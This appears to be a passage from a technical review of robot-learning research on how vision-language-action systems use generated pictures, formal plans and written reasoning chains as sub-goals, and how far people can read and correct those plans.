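A picture can look sensible and still be a poor sub-goal for the robot. *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, October 2026) measured how much this matters. Its video model generates a short video of the task from the camera image and the instruction. Six evenly spaced frames from the video become the sub-goals for the real robot.

A planner then searches for actions that will make the scene look like the next frame. A world model predicts the result of each candidate sequence of actions in a latent space, and the planner gives the sequence a cost:

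J = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

Here ẑ is the predicted result and z_g is the sub-goal picture, compressed in the same way. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest costs, tries variations on them and repeats the process. Its first guess comes from π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, then plans again.

Intermediate pictures help because a robot often has to make the scene look less like the goal before it can reach the goal. If the goal is a photograph of a cup in a bowl, moving the gripper towards the cup may make the camera image less like the photograph, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead is unlikely to choose that move. It is more likely to do so if its next target is a picture of the gripper around the cup.

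The system succeeded in 68.8% of 80 trials across four pick-and-place tasks with a real arm. Its success rate was 55.0% without π0's first guess, and π0 alone had a success rate of 13.8%. The planner failed every time when it had a real photograph of the finished task but no intermediate pictures.

The researchers looked through the generated videos for these tasks, and all of them showed the robot succeeding. But the robot failed in 25 of the 80 trials. Someone who checked only whether the videos led to the right result would have had no warning of those failures.

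In simulation, Liu, Cui and Desingh replaced the generated pictures with frames from an expert's recording that began from the same position, changing nothing else. In the Push-T task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and LIBERO-10 contains ten two-stage tasks.

| Task | Success with generated pictures | Success with expert pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, short | 80.0% | 90.0% |
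| Push-T, medium | 63.3% | 93.3% |
| Push-T, long | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 60.0% | 88.0% |

Better pictures would therefore have prevented many of the failures. The generated pictures may have been blurry or out of step with the robot's progress, or they may have shown states it couldn't reach or failed to show the finished task. The researchers replaced all the pictures at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each problem contributed.

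Timing is a particular problem because the planner follows a fixed schedule. On the real robot, it plans and acts twice for each picture, then moves on to the next whether or not the scene matches. If the gripper misses the cup, the next picture may still show the cup in the air. An attentive person could spot the mismatch, but the planner has no step for returning to the earlier picture. Like the other studies, this one tested only whether the pictures help control the robot.

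### Pictures that go stale

A good picture becomes misleading if the scene changes after the network draws it. CoT-VLA draws a new picture after each short sequence of actions, and π0.7 does so at least every few seconds. PILOT and the storyboard method draw all their pictures at the start. If somebody moves the mug after that, the storyboard will still show the robot picking it up from its old place.

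Liu, Chi and colleagues list this as a cause of failure, along with objects that slip and objects the camera couldn't see at the start. They tested a smaller disturbance by shifting the robot's hand about two centimetres once in each attempt, and average success fell from 95.5% to 92.1%. The policy could recover because it still received live camera images. They did not test removing an object.

One advantage of planning everything at the start is that a person could check the whole plan before the robot moves. The storyboard takes about ten seconds to generate, and the robot doesn't move until it is finished. A robot that redraws its sub-goal every few seconds gives more current information but less time to read it. With either design, a person who sees an outdated picture can't be sure what the robot will do next, because the policy may follow the picture or the camera image.

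### Sub-goals that stay inside the network

Much of the work of drawing a picture goes into details the policy doesn't need, such as the texture of the table. Some systems from 2026 therefore predict the sub-goal only as latent features. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *ACROSSWAM1.0*, published in August, describe one that builds on an earlier method called LaWAM. A pretrained image network turns the camera image into features h, one list of numbers for each patch of the image. The policy predicts 32 numbers z that summarise how the scene should change, and a decoder D combines the two:

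ĥ = D(h, z)

The result, ĥ, contains the predicted features of the future scene. Another part of the network uses these features to choose the next 50 actions. The policy never needs an image that a person could look at.

The reason is efficiency. Zhang and Wu note that generating pixels can account for most of a system's size and delay. Their whole policy has about 1.5 billion parameters, roughly a tenth as many as π0.7's world model alone, and succeeded in 97.45% of 2,000 simulated LIBERO trials. They cite a delay of 187 milliseconds for LaWAM, compared with the 1.25 seconds π0.7 takes to generate its images, although the hardware may differ.

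Other researchers have asked whether a robot still needs to predict the future after training. *PRIME W0* (Peng, Jin et al., 2026) discusses a system called Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video during training but generates none when it runs, and still performs competitively. This suggests that much of the benefit may come from what the network learns by predicting. If so, there would be no performance reason to generate images for people to see.

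Peng and colleagues kept the pictures in their own system, partly because people can interpret them. A world model generates each one in the background from the previous camera image, so the policy can start processing the current view without waiting for it. When the researchers built up the policy one component at a time, adding the pictures raised success from 89.6% to 93.8% on LIBERO-Long and from 63.5% to 70.8% on real robots. Two later additions raised it to 98.6% and 78.1%. Attempts also tended to succeed when the predicted picture closely matched what the camera recorded next, with a correlation of 0.79. A poor match might therefore indicate a problem, but it could be a result of the robot going wrong as well as a cause. The researchers did not test whether people could use such mismatches as a warning, and they caution that a misaligned picture may mislead the policy.

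Hiding the sub-goal also makes errors harder to diagnose. In two simulated tasks, Zhang and Wu changed only the word "left" or "right" in the instruction. In the trials they classed as conflicting, an earlier policy put the object on the requested side in 52 of 190 completed placements. A readable sub-goal might have shown whether the policy was aiming for the wrong side or for the correct side but moving badly.

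Zhang and Wu trained a separate decoder to turn the features into pictures for display. Its images keep the layout of the scene over short periods but become blurred over longer ones. The policy never receives these images, so if the decoder drew a cup in the wrong place, it would mislead the person watching without changing the robot's movements.

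## Inferring a readable plan from an instruction and camera data

If a robot shows its whole plan before it moves, a person can catch a misunderstanding while it is still harmless. Suppose someone asks for the blue block to be put on the yellow one, but the robot plans to put it on the red one. The robot will still reach for, grip and lift the blue block correctly, so a display of only the next sub-goal would look right until the block was in the air. A full plan would show the wrong destination from the start, and the person could give a clearer command without stopping a moving arm.

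In *Prospection*, Paxton, Bisk and colleagues tried to produce a readable plan from everyday language and raw sensor data. They trained a network called DreamCell to turn a command into a list of steps, a predicted image of each step's result, and the gripper positions needed to carry out the steps.

### From a command to a gripper position

People wrote commands for the study, such as "put the blue cube onto the yellow cube". DreamCell receives the command along with colour and depth images and readings from the arm. One encoder compresses the command into a list of numbers, L. Another compresses the current view and the view from before the task began into a latent state, z.

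A sub-goal module combines L and z and outputs up to five sub-goals in order. Each is a triple of a verb, the object the arm should move towards and the object already in the gripper, if any. For this command, the verbs should be align, grasp, lift, move and release. The align step takes the empty gripper to the blue cube, and the triple (move, yellow, blue) later takes the blue cube to the yellow one.

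A prediction module then estimates how carrying out a sub-goal will change the latent state:

ẑₜ₊₁ = zₜ + Δz

The change Δz depends on the current latent state and the triple. The module can predict several sub-goals ahead by applying the same calculation to its own predictions. A decoder turns each predicted state into a colour image and a depth image for people to view.

The actor module uses the latent state and the triple to calculate the gripper's target position and orientation, and whether it should open or close. It calculates a separate output for each verb, and the verb in the triple determines which one is used. A conventional motion planner, which has no information about the cubes' positions, then finds a path for the arm.

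### How DreamCell learned

The researchers simulated a YuMi robot arm and four cubes (red, green, yellow and blue). An imperfect expert program attempted 5,015 stacking tasks, and DreamCell trained on the 2,370 attempts that succeeded. For each of these, the researchers paid people online to look at pictures from before and after the task and write two commands that would produce the change. The commands averaged 11 words and could be hard to interpret. One, for the blue and yellow cubes, was "stack the top most cube onto the second highest cube". For comparison, the researchers generated unambiguous commands from a template.

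Several losses ensure that the latent state keeps the information the robot needs. The image loss measures how much the decoded pictures differ from the camera images. A picture can be nearly right and still miss an important detail, so a sub-goal recovery loss also penalises the mistakes of a classifier that infers from the predicted state which sub-goal the robot has just completed. The actor loss adds up the errors in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

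An object loss penalises the network when it can't recover the positions of the four cubes from the latent state. The robot doesn't use these position estimates when it runs, but learning to make them discourages the encoder from discarding that information. After training these parts, the researchers fixed the latent space and trained the sub-goal module. The module's loss grows as it assigns less probability to the correct verb and objects.

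### Results with everyday language

An attempt succeeded if the cube ended up within 1.5 centimetres of its target in each horizontal direction and within 0.5 centimetres vertically. The researchers replaced some of DreamCell's outputs with correct ones to find where errors arose.

| What the robot received | Success |
|---|---|
| Correct gripper poses | 98.4% |
| Correct sub-goals | 90.4% |
| Template commands | 87.8% |
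| Commands that people wrote | 77.1% |

Supplying the correct sub-goals, an intervention on the readable part of the plan, raised success from 77.1% to 90.4%. This is good evidence that the arm acts on the triples. The design also supports this, because the command can affect the arm only through the triples, much as the final goal in Dot-to-Dot affects the arm only through the dot.

The same figures suggest that a person could prevent a little over half of the failures by reading the plan and correcting its sub-goals. About 23% of attempts failed with commands that people wrote. Most of the failures that correct sub-goals wouldn't have prevented came from inaccurate gripper poses, which a list of steps doesn't reveal. In one example, the robot gripped the cube, but small errors spoiled the placement. Other attempts failed because a cube was out of the camera's view.

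The researchers also measured how often the predicted sub-goals matched the expert's, from one to five steps ahead.

| Commands and part of the sub-goal | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, verb | 84.0% | 87.9% | 93.0% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Template, object to move towards | 91.5% | 90.4% | 93.0% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Template, whole triple | 82.9% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
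| Written by people, verb | 84.2% | 87.8% | 92.9% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Written by people, object to move towards | 87.8% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| Written by people, whole triple | 79.6% | 83.8% | 89.1% | 93.7% | 98.2% |

The next step was the hardest to predict. Many errors occurred during the change from one step to another, when either verb was reasonable. For example, DreamCell might predict "grasp" slightly before the expert program began to grasp, which need not cause any harm. Later predictions were easier because fewer plausible continuations remained.

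Verb accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of command, so everyday language mainly made the objects harder to identify. Someone checking a plan should therefore pay most attention to which cubes it names. The verbs always came in the same order, and with four cubes to pick up and three possible destinations for each, DreamCell only had to choose between 12 plans. Its results don't show whether it could produce a readable plan for a longer or more varied task.

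### Pictures the robot doesn't need

The arm depends on the triples but not on the pictures. The actor reads the latent state, which the decoder draws for people to look at. When the researchers removed the image loss from training, nothing trained the decoder to produce recognisable pictures, yet the robot still succeeded in 89.5% of tests. When they also removed the object loss, it succeeded in 88.6%. *Prospection* doesn't specify which kind of command these tests used, but both figures fall between the results for template commands and for correct sub-goals.

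The researchers conclude that the image loss may help and does no harm. The result also means that the robot can work well even when its pictures are useless to a person watching the screen. A well-trained decoder may still show fairly well what the latent state contains, but its pictures are only for display, like those from Zhang and Wu's separate decoder.

A preview can also show the movement itself. *Auriga Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a system that works out the entire motion before the robot moves and draws the gripper's path on the camera image. The robot can carry out only the previewed motion, and it stops if it deviates by more than a set tolerance. An AI model inspects the preview while the simulation is paused, but a person could look at the same drawing.

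### Commands with more than one meaning

In some of DreamCell's tests, the command was to put the blue block on the "other" one, without saying which. The system picked up the blue block and, in every example shown, chose red as the destination. It did not indicate that the command was ambiguous. A person who saw (move, red, blue) before the arm moved could have corrected the system if they had meant the green block.

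But the displayed plan would look just as definite as one for a clear command, so the person would have to notice the problem unaided. Some newer systems ask a question instead. In an example from *SG-CoT* (2026), a user asks for the block inside the red bowl. The planner checks a structured description of the scene and finds two red bowls, one holding a yellow block and the other a blue block, so it asks which block the user means before acting. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) argues that VLAs typically fail on ambiguous requests because they act without asking.

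A clarifying question helps only if the system detects the ambiguity. If it misinterprets the instruction with high confidence, nothing triggers a question, and a displayed plan may be the person's only warning. A robot could use both methods, since they address different mistakes.

Paxton and colleagues suggested that a user could look at DreamCell's plan and approve it or give a new command, but they left this for future work. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025) tested a similar process, in which people asked for changes to a plan that a robot had derived from visual data. They needed an average of 2.4 rounds, and everyone ended up with a plan that completed the cleaning task. Participants rated the changes as only partly satisfactory for 4 of 24 requests, because the language model had left out something they wanted or added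 something they hadn't asked for. People therefore need to check a corrected plan as carefully as the original.

Users may find it easier to check a plan by watching it than by reading it. *SHRIMP* (2026) presents an interface in which users first watch a simulation of the plan and then select individual steps to see the robot perform them. If the simulation is realistic enough, this could reveal problems with movement that a list of verbs and objects leaves out.

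### Writing the task as a formal problem

DreamCell learns which steps usually follow one another, but it doesn't check that they are logically possible. Another approach is to have a model describe the situation in a formal language and leave the planning to a conventional program. Planners commonly use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which divides the description into two files. The domain file contains the predicates and each operator's preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the goal and the facts that are true at the start.

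People can read both files and check a fact such as on(green, red) by looking at the table. Like the operators in *VisualPredicator*, the files faithfully show why the planner chose its steps, but the model that wrote the problem file may have described the scene incorrectly.

*Vision-Language Interpreter for Robot Task Planning* (Shirai, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) introduced ViLaIn, a system that writes the problem file from one photograph and an instruction. An object detector finds the items in the photograph, and a captioning model describes each one. GPT-4 turns the captions and the objects' positions into a list of initial facts, then uses the instruction to write the goal. People supply the domain file, descriptions of the objects and three worked examples.

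If the planner can't use the file, it returns an error message. The file might include a fact about a cucumber that isn't in the list of objects, or have red on blue and blue on red. GPT-4 then explains what probably went wrong and writes a new version of the file, up to twice.

The researchers generated 100 files for each of three kinds of task: simple cooking, block stacking and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where discs are moved between pegs. They checked whether each file had a valid plan and whether it contained all the correct objects, initial facts and goals.

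| Task | Valid plan | All correct objects, facts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 99% | 71% |
| Blocks | 94% | 36% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 58% | 12% |

A plan can be logical but based on the wrong scene. In some of the block problems, GPT-4 represented a stack upside down. A planner can still work out how to rearrange that stack, but the real robot will reach for a block that has others on top of it.

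Feedback from the planner greatly improved the cooking files. Without it, only 18% had a valid plan and 9% were complete. But the planner can detect only problems that are badly written or impossible to solve. It has no access to the photograph, so it can't detect a plausible but false fact. When the researchers had GPT-4 write the whole block problem at once, the share of files with a valid plan rose from 94% to 99%, while the share that were complete fell from 36% to 13%. A display that reported only "valid plan found" would have shown this change as an improvement.

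### What newer models get right

Vision-language models have since become much better at writing these files. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, a large open model. They compared asking each model for a plan directly with five ways of having it write the problem file for a planner. One of the three test sets contained 102 problems with real blocks, each shown in four photographs from a camera on a robot arm, and the correct plans averaged 12 steps. On all three sets, having the model write the file and then using a planner worked far better than direct planning, though the model had to generate more text.

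Both models were more likely to leave out a true fact than to include a false one. For example, if a block is on the table with nothing on top of it, the file needs two facts, but the models often gave only one. Omissions matter because planners of this kind usually treat any fact not in the file as false. They may also be harder for a person to spot, since a false fact can be checked against the scene, but noticing a missing one requires remembering what should be in the file.

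*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) prevents some mistakes by limiting what the model can write. The model first lists the objects and their types. It can then build facts only from listed objects of the right type, so a cucumber that isn't on the list can't appear in a fact. The table compares this method with ViLaIn on ViLaIn's own tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for both. The figures are the percentages of problems for which each system found a successful plan.

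| Task | ViLaIn, with two corrections | SYMBOLIZER |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 90% | 100% |
| Blocks | 79% | 90% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 20% | 20% |

With the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, SYMBOLIZER reached 50% on the Tower of Hanoi. Azirar and colleagues point out that ViLaIn's corrections can make the goal less accurate, because the model rewrites the file to make it solvable without rechecking it against the scene.

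In a separate experiment, Azirar and colleagues had the planner try actions in a simulator instead of using written operators. It solved 95% of problems in one block-stacking environment and 60% in a kitchen, compared with 40% in each when the vision-language model planned directly. This saves people from writing operators, but it removes part of the explanation. A person could still read the facts before and after each step, but no written precondition would show why the robot had to move one block before another.

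Other researchers keep the operators and automate the writing of PDDL. *PDDL-ART* (2026) generates it from a demonstration, a series of images and a written description of the task, and addresses the same problem as the methods that learn predicates from demonstrations. *UniPlan* (2026), which covers robots that move between rooms, has a vision-language model write the objects, initial facts and goal, but forbids it from writing facts about the robot. Those come directly from the robot's systems, which removes one source of error.

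### Checking that the arm can carry out the plan

*Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (Siburian, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) extends ViLaIn to a two-armed robot that prepares food. After the planner finds a sequence of steps, a motion planner looks for collision-free movements for every step, because a plan that seems logical may require one arm to pass through the other. If it can't find them, the system reports which step failed, which arm caused the failure and what was in the way.

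In one example, the first arm couldn't pick up the knife because it would have hit the second arm, which was holding a cucumber in place. GPT-4o can respond to a message about such a failure by adding a fact to the problem file, such as CanNotReach(first arm, knife, knife holder), and the planner then searches for another solution. Here the arms swapped jobs, and a person reading the revised file could see why.

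With up to three such corrections, the system succeeded in an average of about 77% of trials across five cooking tasks, compared with 45% without them. Success ranged from 92% for moving an object to 40% for clearing an obstacle with only one arm. When the language model chose the steps directly, also with corrections, the system did worse by an average of 17.5%. It also often produced a workable plan for the wrong task, such as moving food to the plate instead of the cutting board. Siburian and colleagues found no failures of that kind when the system wrote a formal goal first.

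The plan doesn't explain the robot's movements within a learned skill, and the same is true of ConceptTree's skills. For slicing, the robot uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the planner has only the skill's preconditions, effects, and intended start and end positions. This was a problem on the physical robot, where slicing often pushed the food into positions from which the next step couldn't recover, while the written plan would still have looked correct.

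Readable instructions can also describe the movement itself, at least when the robot only has to choose a path. In Shi, Ye and colleagues' *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), a person and a wheeled robot carry a pipe around obstacles while the person gives spoken directions. A conventional planner generates several paths, and a vision-language model writes a short program that selects one and edits it, for example by making the robot wait or shifting a point on the path. A checker removes any line of the program that would cause a collision.

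Ten participants tried the system with two models, and it succeeded in seven of ten attempts with each. The path planner without spoken directions succeeded twice, and a model that drew the path directly succeeded once. The comparison shows that short, checkable edits can improve control. Shi and colleagues asked participants how safe and responsive the robot was but didn't test whether they could understand the programs. A person who wanted to rely on a program would need to see the version left after the checker removed unsafe lines, because the final path may differ from what they asked for.

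### Plans that change along the way

A problem file normally presents every fact as certain, even if the camera had a poor view. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) gives an example in which a radio appears behind the robot's gripper and the model classifies the robot as holding a book. The robot goes to the bookshelf and detects the error when it arrives.

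Their system, RoVLaP, keeps a probability for each fact. If b is the current probability and the model judges from a new image that the fact has probability p, the odds multiply:

new odds = b/(1 − b) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose the robot starts with no information about whether it is holding the book, so b is 0.5. If the model gives a probability p of 0.7 from the first image, b rises to 0.7. Two more images with the same p raise it to about 0.93. If an image gives the model no evidence either way, p is 0.5 and b doesn't change.

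The planner then takes the smallest set of possible situations whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, and looks for a plan that works in all of them. With a threshold of 0.9 and a single image, the set must include both holding the book and not holding it. After three images, it only needs to include holding it. In another task, the robot opens a cabinet because a bowl might be inside. Someone who read only the list of steps might think this unnecessary, so the display would need to show the probabilities too.

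In a simulated home, RoVLaP succeeded in 86.7% of simple tasks, 57.1% of medium ones and 66.7% of hard ones. A system that also used GPT-4.1 but treated each fact as either true or false succeeded in 40.0%, 21.4% and 0%.

RoVLaP's first plan, however, was valid in only 66.7% of the simple tasks, 50.0% of the medium ones and 22.2% of the hard ones. Many of its successes depended on replanning after the robot had seen more of the home. A person who approved the first plan for a hard task would usually have approved one that couldn't work, and the robot might then have followed a plan the person had never seen. The robot could ask for approval each time the plan changed. Azran and colleagues report that RoVLaP averaged 1.5 to 2.3 plans per task, compared with 4.4 to 10.3 for the system with fixed facts, so the person would have far fewer plans to check.

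## Robots that write out their reasoning before acting

Most VLAs output only actions, but some researchers train them to write text as well. Each time such a policy runs, it generates a reasoning chain, a short text about the scene and the next step, and then generates actions with that text among its inputs. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, write the two stages as

P(R, A | V, L) = P(R | V, L) × P(A | V, L, R)

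V stands for the camera images, L for the instruction, R for the reasoning chain and A for the actions. One instruction allows many different movements, and a written step should narrow them down. But V and L also appear in the second factor, so this kind of policy, unlike DreamCell, can still base its actions on the images and the instruction, regardless of the reasoning it wrote.

### Six steps before each action

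Language models often solve hard problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted it to robots in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They argued that a robot's written reasoning has to refer to what is in front of the camera as well as set out a plan.

Their policy, built on OpenVLA, writes six steps in a fixed order. It restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask and names the next movement, such as "move left". It then gives the gripper's pixel position and, last, each object's name with the coordinates of a box around it. The table shows the first four steps of one chain, slightly shortened.

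| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot in the red bowl |
| Plan | Move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the red bowl, release it |
| Subtask | The carrot is in the gripper, so move to the red bowl |
| Movement | The bowl is to the right of the robot, so move right |

A person can check the subtask line by looking at the arm. If the subtask is to carry an object to the bowl but the gripper is empty, the policy has wrongly counted the grasp as finished. The movement line predicts which way the arm will go next.

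This reasoning chain is for a type of robot whose training data included no reasoning chains. Zawalski and colleagues had no such robot to test, so they could not check whether the arm would have moved correctly.

A chain can also help locate the cause of a failure. In one trial on the researchers' own robot arm, the robot was told to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer. The object step had labelled the hammer "screwdriver", so the fault lay in recognising the object, not in aiming the arm. Zawalski and colleagues caution that this kind of inspection is not foolproof, because a policy could write one plan and follow another, but they found that chains often matched the actions closely in practice.

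### Reasons written after the fact

Robot recordings don't come with reasoning chains, so Zawalski and colleagues generated them automatically. A vision-language model described each scene, an object detector drew boxes around the objects, and other programs located the gripper. Another program labelled each movement by comparing the arm's position with its position four time steps later and choosing one of 729 set phrases. Google's Gemini 1.0 then used the instruction, the scene description and the list of movements to write the plan, the subtasks and a short reason for each step. Labelling more than 2.5 million time steps took seven days.

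Gemini wrote the reasons in the training data after being told that the robot had already succeeded and asked what reasoning would justify each action. These reasons are therefore Gemini's guesses about why a person moved the arm. The trained policy writes its text before it acts, but it learned to do so from justifications written after the movements.

The text still made the robot more successful. Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials per policy on a real arm, many of them with unfamiliar objects or instructions. Success rose from 44% for OpenVLA to 66% with the full chain of reasoning when the camera was in a familiar position, and from 30% to 64% when it was in a new one. A version that wrote out only subtasks reached 48% in both cases, so much of the benefit came from the steps about movements and positions.

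### Correcting a robot by editing its text

The best evidence that a person can use a robot's chain of reasoning comes from an experiment on three difficult kinds of task: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object and picking up any object that wasn't yellow. Without help, the policy succeeded in 32% of attempts. Success rose to 80% when an operator could interrupt each attempt once to say, for example, that the screwdriver was in the back right corner. ChatGPT rewrote the chain to fit the operator's remark, and the policy used the new chain for five steps.

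Some of that gain must come from the extra information, since telling any robot where the screwdriver is ought to help. But when Zawalski and colleagues added the same kind of remark to the instructions given to OpenVLA and RT-2-X, a much larger VLA, neither improved as much. Writing the correction into the chain seems to have made it more effective.

The experiment is weaker evidence that reading the chain helps. An operator who says "release the mushroom now!" may have been watching the gripper rather than reading the chain. To find out whether the text helped, researchers would have to compare operators who could see it with operators who could see only the robot.

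### A new chain every ten actions

DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters, changes how the network produces its actions. The network first writes its chain of reasoning one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. It then generates the next ten actions, of seven numbers each, in a single pass, because the numbers in a movement have no natural order. After carrying them out, the robot takes a new image and writes a new chain.

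When Yin and colleagues trained an existing VLA, π0-FAST, to write a chain and then generate its actions one token at a time, average success on LIBERO fell from 85.5% to 81.3%, and each decision took four times as long. With the split design, the policy reached 96.8% and took 1.4 times as long as the original.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, print a complete reasoning chain from DeepThinkVLA for the instruction "turn on the stove". The chain gives the positions of the stove and its knob (middle right) and the robot arm (top centre), followed by the immediate goal, which is to rotate the knob. A reader can tell which object and which part the robot should touch, but not which way the knob will turn.

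The chains in the training data came from two models. A large vision-language model wrote them for the moments when the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller one learned from these examples to label the frames in between. The policy first learned to imitate the chains and actions together. It then practised in simulation with reinforcement learning, making a group of attempts at each task. Attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, received the score

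Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose six of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success then scores about 0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Training makes every token in a successful attempt, whether text or action, more likely, and every token in a failed attempt less likely. The chain receives a small extra reward for correct format, but nothing checks whether it is true. If the robot succeeds after writing that the bowl is on the left when it is on the right, training reinforces the false statement too. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original.

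Practice by trial and error raised success on LIBERO's longer tasks from 94.2% to 96.2%. Such practice would have been unsafe on a real two-armed robot, so Yin and colleagues trained it by imitation alone, and it succeeded in 45% of 60 attempts.

### Subtasks and thoughts in commercial models

Companies have adopted shorter versions of the same idea. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, unlike its successor π0.7, writes the next subtask itself and then generates actions for it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, a 2025 predecessor of Gemini Robotics 2.5, writes brief reasoning in ordinary language between its actions. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1 writes a "chain of causation" meant to link events on the road to the car's next manoeuvre.

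A subtask such as "pick up the plate" is much quicker to read than a full chain of reasoning, and an operator can notice at a glance if it should have been the cup. But the subtask doesn't include a reason, and it wouldn't have revealed that the policy had mistaken a hammer for a screwdriver.

### The cost of waiting for text

Zawalski and colleagues' policy generates about 350 tokens for each action, compared with OpenVLA's seven. It generates them one at a time, so the robot has to wait before each action. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a policy makes 1 to 1.2 decisions per second, even on a powerful processor with optimised software. The same network makes three to four per second on a weaker processor without generating the reasoning text.

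Reusing parts of the chain saves some of that time. Keeping the high-level steps fixed for five actions made Zawalski and colleagues' policy 24% faster. It succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 63% when it rewrote everything, though they ran only 25 trials. Moving the object boxes earlier in the chain, so that the policy could reuse them too, made it a further 30–50% faster. But in a separate set of 106 trials, this version succeeded 60% of the time and the original 69%. With reuse, the text on a screen may also describe the scene as it was several actions ago.

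A fast policy can generate reasoning faster than a person can read it. At the 20 actions per second used in LIBERO tests, DeepThinkVLA replaces its chain of reasoning after half a second of movement. Most people would need more than ten seconds to read 50 words. A bystander could follow the current subtask, but would have to read the rest from a recording or while the robot was paused.

### Keeping the benefit in training

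A robot could stop writing out its reasoning after training if the text mainly improves what the network learns. Chen and colleagues tested three explanations for why written reasoning helps. Learning to write it might improve the network's internal representation of the scene. Having it as an input during training might make the actions easier to learn. Or the extra tokens might simply give the network more computation.

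Giving the small simulated policy meaningless tokens instead of text lowered its success rate, which ruled out the last explanation for that policy. Supplying the reasoning chains as an input, without training the network to write them, helped a little. Two other methods worked better. In one, the network learned to write chains first and learned to act in a separate stage. In the other, called reasoning dropout, it learned both together, but some training examples left out the chain. Both policies could then act without writing anything.

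Lu, You and colleagues (2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison in *TacitVLA*, published in October, by training three versions of the same network. The first learned no reasoning. The second wrote a chain of reasoning and used it to choose actions. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same chains, but a mask prevented the part of the network that generates actions from reading them, so the robot can act without writing a chain.

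The table combines these results with Yin and colleagues' figures for DeepThinkVLA before reinforcement learning. LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as lighting, camera angle and the robot's starting position. For Chen and colleagues' policies, the middle column gives the result from whichever of their two methods did better on each test.

| Test | No chains at all | Chains in training only | Chains while running too | Slowdown from writing chains |
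|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' policies, simulated (LIBERO-90) | 67.4% | 76.4% | 76.6% | about 3 times |
| Chen and colleagues' policies, real arm | 50.5% | 69.4% | 77.5% | about 3 times |
| DeepThinkVLA, simulated (LIBERO) | 92.7% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 8 times |
| TacitVLA, simulated (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.6% | 72.9% | 73.5% | 3.4 times |
| TacitVLA, simulated driving (scene score) | 46.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% | 2.1 times |

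In all four simulated tests, the robot kept nearly all of the benefit when it wrote nothing. On LIBERO-Plus, TacitVLA produced each set of actions in 147 milliseconds, while the version that waited for its text took 495. Each set lasts 250 milliseconds, so only TacitVLA could have kept the arm moving without a pause.

The exception is the real arm, where writing the chain scored eight points higher than the better of the two silent methods, though each figure has a standard error of four points or more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks are so uniform that a network can memorise the reasoning, while real tasks vary more. Their silent dropout policy tended to pick up the wrong object or hit obstacles, mistakes that a written box or a reason for a movement might have prevented. Lu and colleagues tested TacitVLA only in simulation, so their result doesn't show what happens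 on real robots.

*TacitVLA* also explains why the text might add so little. The policy writes its chain from the images and instruction it already has, so the chain adds computation but no new information. A person's correction does add information, which may be why editing the chain helped Zawalski and colleagues' robot so much. TacitVLA would gain nothing from such an edit, because the part that generates its actions can't read the text. Training can preserve most of the chain's benefit without keeping the text as an input, but people then can't correct the robot by editing the text.

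Other researchers have also concluded that the text matters most during training. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that longer or more explicit reasoning helps only if learning it improves the network's representations. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From*, found that reasoning before acting can make stronger models worse. They propose that the policy generate the action first and the explanation afterwards. The robot wouldn't have to wait and people could still read the explanation, but it would come too late to change the action it describes.

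### Text as a memory

TacitVLA still needs written text for some tasks. In a simulated task called Press Button, the robot must press a button a set number of times, but the camera image doesn't show how many presses it has made. The policy therefore keeps a list of the subtasks it has attempted and receives that list as an input. A version without the list or any training on reasoning succeeded in 7.7% of attempts, compared with 74.3% for TacitVLA and 73.3% for the version that wrote out its reasoning before acting.

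TacitVLA avoids the delay by writing each entry while the arm is already moving. The time before its actions are ready is

T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

where T_action is the time needed to generate actions, T_reason the time needed to write the entry and T_exec the time the arm spends moving. On a set of counting tasks, these were 127, 93 and 800 milliseconds. The text was finished long before the next decision, so the wait was only 127 milliseconds. Writing first would have taken 220.

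This list may be more useful to a person than a chain that changes twice a second. It grows slowly, anyone who watched the robot can check it, and the policy's later actions depend on it. If a supervisor noticed that the list included a press that had missed, they could delete the entry, and the robot should then press again.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

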